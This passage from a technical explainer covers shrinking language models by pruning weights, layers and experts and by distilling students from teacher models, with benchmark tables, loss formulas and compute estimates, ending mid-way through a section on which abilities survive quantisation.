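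*SparseGPT* (2023) reported pruning two of the largest open models of the time, OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, in under 4.5 hours each. The method could delete 60% of each model's weights, more than 100 billion, with a negligible increase in prediction error. However, the tests did not cover the long reasoning and software tasks that people now expect a strong model to handle. The deleted weights were set to zero but scattered through the model, so most users could not save a comparable amount of memory.

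### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Such results can seem to confirm an idea from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). The paper proposes that a dense network with random initial weights contains a smaller network that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from those same initial weights, in at most the same number of training steps. To find such a "winning ticket", researchers train the full network, delete the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and train again.

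The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns a network's initial weights, and the smaller network still needs training, so the hypothesis does not show that a large pretrained model contains a small model that is ready to use. The original method finds the smaller network only after training the large one, so it isn't an easy way to avoid that training. The original experiments also used image networks far smaller than today's language models.

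### Pruning followed by retraining

Developers have had more practical success by removing whole blocks and retraining what is left. Nvidia's Minitron method is the best-known example. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) started from Nemotron-4 15B, a model trained on 8 trillion tokens. They ran 1,024 text samples through it to score the importance of its layers, its attention heads, the neurons inside its layers and the channels that carry numbers between layers. They listed fewer than 20 possible designs of the desired size, retrained each briefly and continued with the best.

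During retraining, the pruned model learns to match the probabilities that the original model, acting as the teacher, assigns to every possible next token at each position in the text. The 8-billion-parameter Minitron needed 94 billion tokens of retraining. Nvidia had trained an earlier model of similar size, Nemotron-3 8B, from scratch on 3.8 trillion, or 40 times as many. Minitron still scored 63.8% on MMLU, compared with 54.7% for the earlier model and 66.6% for the 15-billion-parameter original.

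Pruning saves less compute overall when training the original model is counted. Training models of 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same number of tokens takes compute proportional to 15 + 8 + 4 = 27. Training only the largest and pruning it to make the other two reduces this to slightly more than 15, which is the 1.8-fold saving that Muralidharan and colleagues report for the whole family.

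Xu and colleagues tested whether pruning still helps if a small model trained from scratch gets as much text as the whole pruning process uses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its parameters and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained models with the same architecture as the pruned model from scratch on 50 billion and on 250 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests, in percent.

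| What they removed | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Channels (Minitron) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Two weights in every four (Wanda) | 66.7 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

The pruned models clearly outperformed models trained from scratch on 50 billion tokens. When the models trained from scratch got 250 billion tokens, they beat the Minitron versions but trailed the Wanda versions by about a point or less, and Wanda pruning saves less on ordinary hardware. The advantage of pruning also shrank as more parameters were removed, and it nearly vanished when only about a fifth remained. Structured pruning is therefore most useful when someone has already paid for a good large model.

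Removing layers particularly harms a model's ability to do mathematics and programming. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it on the original model's answers, using a single graphics card. The pruned model recovered about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required it to write an answer. Pruned models even failed at sums with a one-token answer, so the failures were not only due to errors accumulating over a long text. Nvidia's *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) found that narrowing the layers of the same model worked better overall than removing some of them.

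Developers have continued to use the method. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes pruning a 12-billion-parameter model so it could process 128,000 tokens of context on a single A10G card, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) applies the Minitron recipe to a Polish model. In *Ministral 3* (2026), the French company Mistral describes pruning a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion, retraining it, and repeating the process to reach 8 billion and then 3 billion. The original model was the teacher each time.

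The base version of the 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.4% on MMLU, close to the original's 81.0%. The smallest model scored 70.7% on MMLU and 59.2% on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall on which the original scored 79.3%. All three beat the original on a mathematics test, presumably because they learned from new text as well as from the teacher. They were trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, far fewer than the 36 trillion used for the competing Qwen 3 models but far more than Minitron's 94 billion. With that much training, pruning is more a way to give a new model a good starting point than a quick way to shrink an existing model.

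### Removing experts

Experts account for most of the memory in a mixture-of-experts model, so they are the obvious parts to remove. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four models, removing half the experts cut the total number of parameters by 44 to 48%. If the router still picks the same number of experts per token, the pruned model needs less memory but about as much computation as before.

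*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) introduces REAP, a method that scores each expert using only the tokens the router sends to it. For each token, REAP multiplies the weight the router gives the expert by the size of the expert's output, then averages the results. Suppose the router sends 1% of tokens to one expert, with a weight of 0.3 and an output of size 10, and 20% to another, with a weight of 0.1 and an output of size 5. The first expert scores 3 and the second 0.5, so REAP would remove the second. A rule based on how often the router uses each expert would remove the first, which may be a specialist.

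Lasby and colleagues removed a quarter or half of the experts from models with 21 billion to 1 trillion parameters, without retraining. The table shows the results for the two largest models as percentages. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs.

| Model | Experts removed | Writing code | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-turn tool use | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
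| Qwen3-Coder-480B | None | 63.6 | 54.0 | 38.0 | 75.0 |
| | 25% | 62.4 | 54.0 | 39.2 | 74.8 |
| | 50% | 61.9 | 52.2 | 37.1 | 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 | None | 63.1 | 55.4 | 35.5 | 78.0 |
| | 25% | 64.0 | 58.0 | 26.3 | 77.3 |
| | 50% | 62.4 | 57.6 | 16.4 | 64.3 |

Kimi-K2's coding score barely changed, but it lost more than half its score on multi-turn tool use and 14 points on multiple choice. A developer who tested only coding would have missed these losses.

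The good coding results also depended on calibration data that included code. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated with general web text instead, coding accuracy fell sharply, and several compressed models scored zero. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) found the same dependence in mathematics, using a different scoring method. Calibrated with mathematics problems, three models kept essentially all their accuracy on school mathematics after losing a quarter of their experts.

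Evidence is mixed on whether calibrating in English harms a pruned model's other languages. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* found that it damaged models' Lithuanian. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that English calibration worked well across seven languages, but tested only one model, gpt-oss-20b.

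Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, tested REAP on the everyday work of a web-hosting company, using examples of that work for calibration. Qwen3-30B kept 93.6% of its quality on two writing tasks after losing a quarter of its experts, and 70.3% after losing half. Even with half removed, it kept 99% on three simpler tasks, such as sorting products into categories. Most of the loss on marketing emails came from answers that broke the required format or never stopped. They also tried merging experts instead of deleting them, which usually did worse. Lasby and colleagues suggest that merging can fail because a router may combine two experts in different proportions for each token, while a merged expert fixes those proportions.

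### Why pruning has had less effect than quantisation

Rounding weights to 4 bits, a form of quantisation, usually does little harm and needs no retraining. Structured pruning usually saves less memory, and recovering the lost ability can take retraining on tens of billions of tokens. Someone with one graphics card can quantise a downloaded model but can't easily repeat Minitron's pruning and retraining. A company that can afford the retraining may choose to train or distil a new small model instead.

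Removing experts takes little computing power, but the models that benefit most are very large. At 4 bits, Kimi-K2's roughly 1 trillion parameters take up more than 500 GB. With half its experts removed, the model would still need more than 250 GB.

Pruning is becoming more useful in combination with quantisation. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how Nvidia fitted a model that began with 120 billion parameters into 24 GB. Nvidia ranked the experts with REAP's score, kept between 240 and 496 of the 512 in each layer, and made the remaining experts narrower. After pruning and 120 billion tokens of distillation, the model had 74 billion parameters and took up 148 GB at 16 bits. Nvidia then reduced the total to 22.1 GB by rounding the experts' weights to about 2 bits, with further training to limit the damage.

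| Test | Original, 16-bit | Pruned, 16-bit | Pruned, about 2-bit | Qwen 3.6 35B, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual accuracy) | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 19.5 |

These are Nvidia's own results, and the pruned model received extra training for computer tasks, so the differences cannot be attributed to pruning alone. Pruning shrank the model by a factor of 1.6 and quantisation by a factor of 6.7. Nvidia also found it better to keep a larger model at fewer bits than a smaller one at more bits. But the original 120 billion parameters would have taken up 31 GB even with every weight at about 2 bits, so quantising to that level would not have met the 24 GB target.

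## Distillation: training a small model on a larger one's output

Minitron's developers retrained each pruned model with the original as its teacher. The same training works on a small model, called the student, that shares no weights with the teacher. Distillation needs the teacher's output but not always its weights, so the teacher can be a hosted model.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

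Suppose a training text reads "She poured the milk into the cup". Ordinary training raises the probability of "cup" and treats "glass" and "volcano" as equally wrong. A good teacher model gives "glass" a fair probability and "volcano" almost none. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed training the student on all of these probabilities, which they called soft targets. Their example was an image classifier that has a small chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck but a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot. The relative probabilities of wrong answers contain information about how the teacher generalises that the correct label alone lacks.

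The teacher's last layer gives each option a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities.

| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| glass | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| volcano | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

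Raising the temperature helps when the teacher is nearly certain. In one of Hinton and colleagues' examples, the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. These probabilities show which other digits the 2 resembles, but they hardly affect the loss at a temperature of 1. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) likewise notes that if the teacher is too confident, soft targets look like ordinary labels and distillation loses its purpose.

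The student's loss usually combines the two kinds of target:

(1 − λ) × H(correct answer, student) + λ × T² × H(teacher, student)

H is the cross-entropy, which for soft targets is −Σ p_i ln q_i. Here p_i and q_i are the probabilities that the teacher and student assign to option i at temperature T. The first term uses a temperature of 1, and λ balances the terms. A higher temperature shrinks the corrections from the soft targets roughly in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² restores their weight.

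Suppose the student gives the three words probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. Its ordinary loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51, and its loss against the teacher's unrounded probabilities is 0.62. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would have a loss of 0.44, because the teacher doesn't put all its probability on one word. The remaining 0.18, which distillation training is meant to reduce to zero, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's.

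Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. The smaller network made 74 when trained on the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network trained alone had none of the large network's safeguards against overfitting.

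In a second experiment, the team removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still learned something about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when processing other digits. At first it misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because it had learned that 3 was very unlikely. After the team corrected the one setting that made 3 seem so unlikely, the student recognised 98.6% of them.

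Training on soft targets can also compress several models into one. Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten speech-recognition networks, which raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%. They then distilled that average into a single network of the same design, which reached 60.8%.

Researchers do not agree on why distillation works. Busbridge and colleagues, who ran a large study of distillation at Apple, list several proposed explanations, including the information in wrong answers and a reduction in training noise. They got the best results with language models at a temperature of 1. One likely reason is that several words can usually follow a piece of text, so the teacher's probabilities are already spread out. Leaving out the correct next token made no clear difference.

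### What the student needs from the teacher

A developer who has the teacher's weights can run the teacher over any text and record the probabilities. A model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens produces 200,000 probabilities at each position, or about 400 KB at two bytes each. Storing them for a trillion tokens of text would take 400 petabytes, so developers compute the probabilities during training or keep only the largest. The student also normally has to divide text into the same tokens as the teacher. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes a way to distil between model families that use different tokens.

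The student can instead learn from the teacher's written answers. The developer sends the teacher a set of prompts, collects the replies and trains the student on them as ordinary text. Each reply is a sample from the teacher's probabilities, so with enough replies the student learns those probabilities. But a single sample carries less information than the full set of probabilities. In the example above, "volcano" would turn up about once in 60 replies.

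If the teacher is a reasoning model, its replies may include the reasoning trace. Training uses the same software, but the student learns from thousands of tokens of reasoning rather than a short answer.

In the last method, on-policy distillation, the student rather than the teacher writes the answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token the student chose.

| What the student learns from | With the teacher's weights | Through a paid service |
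|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Yes | Only partly, if the service reports the likeliest tokens and their probabilities |
| Answers | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning traces | Yes | Only if the service shows the full trace |
| Grades for the student's own tokens | Yes | Only if the service will score text that the customer supplies |

A customer can always ask a hosted model whether an answer is right. This gives a single score for the whole answer, which is useful for reinforcement learning but much less informative than a score for every token. The service's terms may prohibit this use.

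People use "distillation" in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group, reserves it for training on the larger model's output probabilities and calls generated text synthetic data. DeepSeek calls its small reasoning models distilled, although it trained them only on generated text. The broader definition is more useful for tracing who gains access to an ability, since both methods transfer it from one model to another.

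Synthetic data also includes text that does not train a model to answer the way its teacher does. A model may write practice problems, filter web pages or, as Epoch AI reports of Kimi K2, help build whole training environments with tools and tasks. Some cases, such as phi-4, belong in both categories. Its developers used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to write part of its training text, and Epoch AI estimates that this took computation equal to about a quarter of phi-4's pre-training budget.

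Training on a teacher model's answers uses the same loss as fine-tuning on human-written text. The practical difference is that a teacher can produce hundreds of thousands of worked solutions on request, including the checks and false starts that people rarely write down.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which software checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. Near the end of one stage, DeepSeek collected many of the model's outputs and discarded the poor ones. That left about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems and the rest general requests, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DeepSeek then fine-tuned existing small open-weight models on R1's output. It did this instead of using reinforcement learning on them, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

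*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the 32-billion-parameter student with a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the student scored 72.6% and the other model scored 47.0%. The table also includes scores from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) and Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*.

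| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8 |
| Student built on Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 55.5 |
| Student built on Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 69.7 |
| Student built on Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 72.6 |
| Student built on Llama | 70 billion | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek's model trained by reinforcement learning alone | 32 billion | 47.0 |
| QwQ-32B, from Alibaba | 32 billion | 79.5 |

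The 32-billion-parameter student scored about 7 points below a teacher with 21 times as many parameters. The Llama student was more than twice as large as the 32-billion-parameter student but scored lower, which suggests that the student's starting model matters as well as its size.

QwQ-32B also learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and it scored higher than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek's result therefore shows only that one reinforcement learning recipe did badly on a small model. It is still good evidence that distillation is easier. A developer with a suitable set of traces needs only ordinary fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning requires problems with checkable answers and a great many attempts at them.

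### Grading the student's own attempts

A student model that learns from a teacher's traces trains only on text the teacher wrote. When it later makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from text unlike any in its training, which makes further mistakes more likely. These errors can build up more in long answers. A student may also copy a teacher's confident style without matching its accuracy.

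Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, compares training a small model on a larger one's output to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions that a beginner gets into. It compares reinforcement learning to playing alone and learning only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a coach who grades each of the beginner's own moves.

The student first writes an answer. The teacher then processes the answer once and assigns a probability to each token in it. The software scores each token as

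ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

and adjusts the student to make tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the student wrote "glass" with a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.12, the score is ln(0.12 / 0.30) = −0.92. If the student wrote "cup" at 0.60 and the teacher gives it 0.87, the score is +0.37. The teacher can process the whole answer in parallel, which is much faster than writing one.

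The negative of the average score is also a KL divergence, but the average is over what the student writes rather than what the teacher would write. Researchers call this reverse KL, and it affects the student differently when the student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher solves a problem with algebra half the time and geometry the other half. Ordinary distillation penalises a student that leaves out either method, so a small student may learn both badly. Reverse KL mainly penalises a student for writing what the teacher would not, so the student can settle on algebra and do it well.

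Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated the question only as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed from the preceding text.

Alibaba used this method, which it calls strong-to-weak distillation, for its smaller Qwen3 models. The students were five conventional models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Alibaba first trained each student on answers generated by larger models, with and without reasoning traces. It then had the student generate its own answers and adjusted the student's token probabilities to bring them closer to those of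 Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

The company compared this second stage with reinforcement learning, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had completed the first stage.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

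Distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the GPU hours, not counting those used to train the larger models. It also raised the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem would succeed, so the student had not merely become more consistent on problems it could already solve.

The two largest students came close to Qwen3-32B, although the bigger teacher kept a clear lead on mathematics and programming.

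| Test | Qwen3-14B, student | Qwen3-30B-A3B, student | Qwen3-32B, teacher | Qwen3-235B-A22B, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 72.9 | 81.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.0 | 65.8 | 68.4 | 71.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 63.5 | 62.6 | 65.7 | 70.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.4 | 86.5 | 85.0 | 83.4 |

Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment in a simpler form. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 examples, reaching 60% on AIME 2024, and then raised the score to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. It estimated that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning instead would have taken about 2 million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lower figure applies if the examples already exist, and the higher one includes the computation needed to generate them. Both are extrapolated from the trend up to 400,000 examples, and the company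 sells a training service that supports the method. Still, Alibaba's measured saving in GPU hours falls within the same range.

On-policy distillation depends on the teacher's scores being reliable for text the teacher would not have written. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) finds that the teacher's guidance gets worse as the student's answer gets longer. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the method will work on very long tasks. *Muted Distillation* (2026) nevertheless applies it to agents, which use tools over many turns.

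### Muse Glimmer and other recent models

Fu, Huang and colleagues see a shared shift towards on-policy distillation in the public reports on three Chinese models, Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. Some developers use several teachers. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a version that has a separate teacher for each subject and sends each question to the matching one.

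Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model released on 10 August 2026, combines most of these methods. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, a much more closely held model. According to Meta's account, which IT-Online reproduces, Muse Glimmer first learned from Muse Spark's probabilities on a mix of text similar to the teacher's own. Meta then trained it on longer texts with richer reasoning traces and on human-written data. The last phase combined fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

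Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the page that accompanies the quantised versions, compares the model with two others of similar size.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Atlas (tool use) | 75.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 76.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (computer tasks) | 51.7 | 43.4 | 60.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 83.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 |

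Muse Glimmer leads clearly on tool use, but Qwen 3.6 beats it on the other three tests. These are Meta's own figures, and they do not isolate the effect of distillation, because the three models differ in training data and many other ways. They also do not show how much of Muse Spark's ability Muse Glimmer retained. Meta describes Muse Glimmer only as "generally less capable". *Life After Llama* notes that Meta has not disclosed how many parameters Muse Spark has.

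Meta also quantised the student, which was already small enough to fit on one expensive graphics card. The smaller 4-bit version takes up 16.8 GB, so it fits on a 24 GB consumer card, and it loses 1.0% of the full-precision model's average score across 15 benchmarks.

### How good the teacher should be

Busbridge and colleagues measured how a student's loss depends on its teacher. They trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, varying the size and training of teachers and students separately. Their formula for the student's loss is

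L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the student learns from. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the results. The term in brackets resembles the scaling law for ordinary training and falls as the student gets larger or learns from more text. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could achieve by ordinary training, and it grows as the teacher improves. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

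The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A large teacher with little training and a small one with a lot of training produce equally good students if their losses are equal. The smaller teacher is then the better choice, because it takes less compute to run over the student's training text.

A better teacher lowers L_T, the teacher's loss, which helps the student, but it also raises g, the student's shortfall, because the teacher is harder to match. In an invented example, the teacher's loss falls from 2.40 to 2.30 but the shortfall grows from 0.15 to 0.30, so the student's loss rises from 2.55 to 2.60 and the stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it depends on the student's training as well as its size, so a student with more training can make use of a better teacher.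 Thinking Machines Lab may have met the same effect in its experiment. It used Qwen3-8B as the teacher because that model worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one.

Distillation also loses its advantage if the student has enough data. Ordinary training can eventually reach the lowest loss possible for a model of the student's size, while distillation reaches it only with the ideal teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation does better up to a certain amount of computation, which is greater for larger students, and that ordinary training matches or beats it beyond that point.

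This may explain some conflicting reports about distillation. Busbridge and colleagues cite better results from it in Google's Gemma models and Nvidia's Minitron, but worse results in another study. Their law covers students that learn from a teacher's probabilities during general training on web text. It does not directly predict what happens when a developer fine-tunes a finished model on reasoning traces, as DeepSeek did, or uses on-policy distillation.

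### Who pays for the teacher

By the rules of thumb for training and inference, distilling a student from a teacher's probabilities takes about

6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

The compute used in distillation, measured in FLOP, includes training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher. For example, an 8-billion-parameter student might learn from 1 trillion tokens, using a 70-billion-parameter teacher trained on 15 trillion.

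| Cost | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | 0.7% |
| Running the teacher | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.2% |
| Training the teacher | 6.3 × 10^24 | 97.1% |

If the teacher already exists, the student's developer pays only the first two costs, about 3% of the total. Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who must train a teacher and wants only one student always gets a better result by using all the computation for ordinary training. Distillation can make sense if the teacher has other uses, such as serving customers, or if the developer plans to distil several students from it.

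A distilled model is cheap to train because someone has already paid to train its teacher. Meta and Alibaba trained both teacher and student, so they can spread the teacher's cost over a family of models. An outside developer who distils from an open-weight model, or from a hosted model's answers, avoids most of that cost. DeepSeek reports that for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, reinforcement learning alone ran for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts at problems in each, or more than 5 million attempts in total. Anyone who fine-tunes on R1's traces benefits from this kind of training without repeating it.

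Epoch AI points out that policies based on training compute typically count the student's training and leave out the teacher's. In the example above, they would count less than 1% of the computation behind the student.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

A student that matched its teacher perfectly would make the same mistakes. To do better, it needs something the teacher's raw output lacks.

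Filtering can give the student better examples than the teacher produces on average. If a teacher solves a problem in six attempts out of ten and the developer keeps only the correct ones, every example the student sees for that problem is right. The student can also learn from new human text, from several specialised teachers, or from reinforcement learning after distillation. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student, with a different prompt for each role. The teacher's prompt might contain the solution, for example, so that the model learns to do without help what it can already do with help.

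A student may also have more capacity than its teacher. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites earlier work in which students of the same size matched or beat their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues included teachers smaller than their students, and some students ended with a lower loss than their teachers. Their formula always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss, so it can't predict this result and treats such cases as near-ties. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to use the effect deliberately. It compares a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning and uses the difference to guide an 8-billion-parameter model, which makes each training step take 20% longer.

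Small students sometimes beat large teachers on individual tests. Both Qwen3 students in the table above followed instructions slightly better than either teacher, but they scored lower on mathematics, science and programming. None of these results shows a small student outperforming a frontier teacher in all areas. *DeepSeek-R1* cautions that advances beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

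## Which abilities survive compression

Compression can preserve one ability and damage another, as it did in the pruned versions of Kimi-K2. Any claim about what a compressed model can still do therefore has to specify the ability and the test.

### What it means to retain a capability

A compressed model retains a capability if it succeeds at a stated kind of task about as often as the original does under the same conditions, including the tools, time, number of attempts and number of mistakes the test allows. "About as often" means within a margin that the tester chooses in advance, which must be wider than chance variation. For a distilled model, the original is its teacher.

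Models usually pick each token at random, weighted by its probability, so even an unquantised model's benchmark score varies from run to run. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) put this variation at about 1% in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*. They call a quantised model task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within that range. A stricter standard, distribution-lossless, requires the quantised model's next-token probabilities to be almost the same as the original's.

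The overlap between the two models is calculated by taking the smaller of their probabilities for each possible next token and adding these up. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the quantised model gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The overlap is 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.90, so the two models can pick the same token at most 90% of the time. The stricter standard requires an average overlap of 99%. Even at that level, if agreement at each token were independent, the models would write the same 100-token passage only about 37% of the time.

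Helcig and colleagues gave more bits to the layers that were most sensitive to rounding. They kept benchmark accuracy with as few as 3.3 bits per weight, but needed 5 to 6 bits to meet the stricter standard. On Llama-3.1-8B, a grid shifted to fit the range of the weights reached 99% overlap at 5.5 bits, while a grid centred on zero needed 7. If a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, a centred grid has to run from −1.2 to 1.2, which makes its steps 1.2 times as large and the variance of the rounding error 1.44 times as large.

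### The same score with different answers

Suppose a model and its compressed version each answer 100 questions.

| | Compressed version right | Compressed version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Original wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Suppose a model and its compressed version both score 80% on a test, but only 75% of the questions are answered correctly by both. Then 5% of the answers have changed from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "correctness agreement" for the share of questions that both models get right. When both models score 80%, this share can be anywhere from 60% to 80%. At 60%, 40% of the answers would have changed between right and wrong without affecting the score.

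In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantisation schemes to models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and ran seven standard tests. Accuracy generally stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. When they pruned one model, the number of changed answers rose steadily as they removed more layers, while accuracy barely moved.

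Compression corrects as many answers as it spoils, even though a four-option question has three wrong options, because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's preferred option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability when it was right and by only 0.43 when it was wrong. Small leads are easier to overturn, and one 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's right answers but 13.2% of its wrong ones. At least about a third of the changed wrong answers become right.

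*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) supports this explanation. In one of its two models, questions on which the original gave its preferred answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16% of the test but accounted for at least 86% of the changed answers. A few confident answers also changed with the 4-bit NVFP4 format, 11 of the 18,125 that the original gave with at least 90% confidence.

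Agreement with the original model's answers matters most to someone replacing a model in a working product, where customers may depend on them. A tester who wants to know what a compressed model can do needs its success rate on the task itself. The two measures are related. Dutta and colleagues found that models with many changed answers also did worse in open-ended conversation, as judged by GPT-4 and by the researchers themselves.

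### Facts and reasoning

A model has to store a fact such as a person's birthplace separately from most other facts, but it can use the same method of long division on any pair of numbers. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a language model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even after each parameter is rounded to 8 bits. They trained small models on invented biographies so that they could calculate exactly how much information there was to learn.

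On that estimate, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold at most 16 billion bits of facts, and a model half the size can hold half as many. A model near its limit should therefore lose many of its facts when pruned or distilled into a small student. It can also lose facts through rounding. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

Compressed models probably lose rare facts first. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which compression disproportionately harmed performance on rare and underrepresented inputs. When a fact appeared only a few times in training, the model probably scores the right answer only slightly above the alternatives, so a small error introduced by compression can change its answer.

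Reasoning has a different weakness, because one bad step can spoil a long solution. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it solves 61% of problems. If compression lowers its accuracy per step to 98%, the model solves 36%.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, measured these abilities separately. They used GPTQ to produce 293 quantised versions of Qwen3 and Llama-3 models and ran 14 tests, which they sorted into recall of facts, application of knowledge, and reasoning. For each type they fitted

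−ln(a) = A × N^α × (log₂ B)^β × (log₂ C)^γ × G^δ

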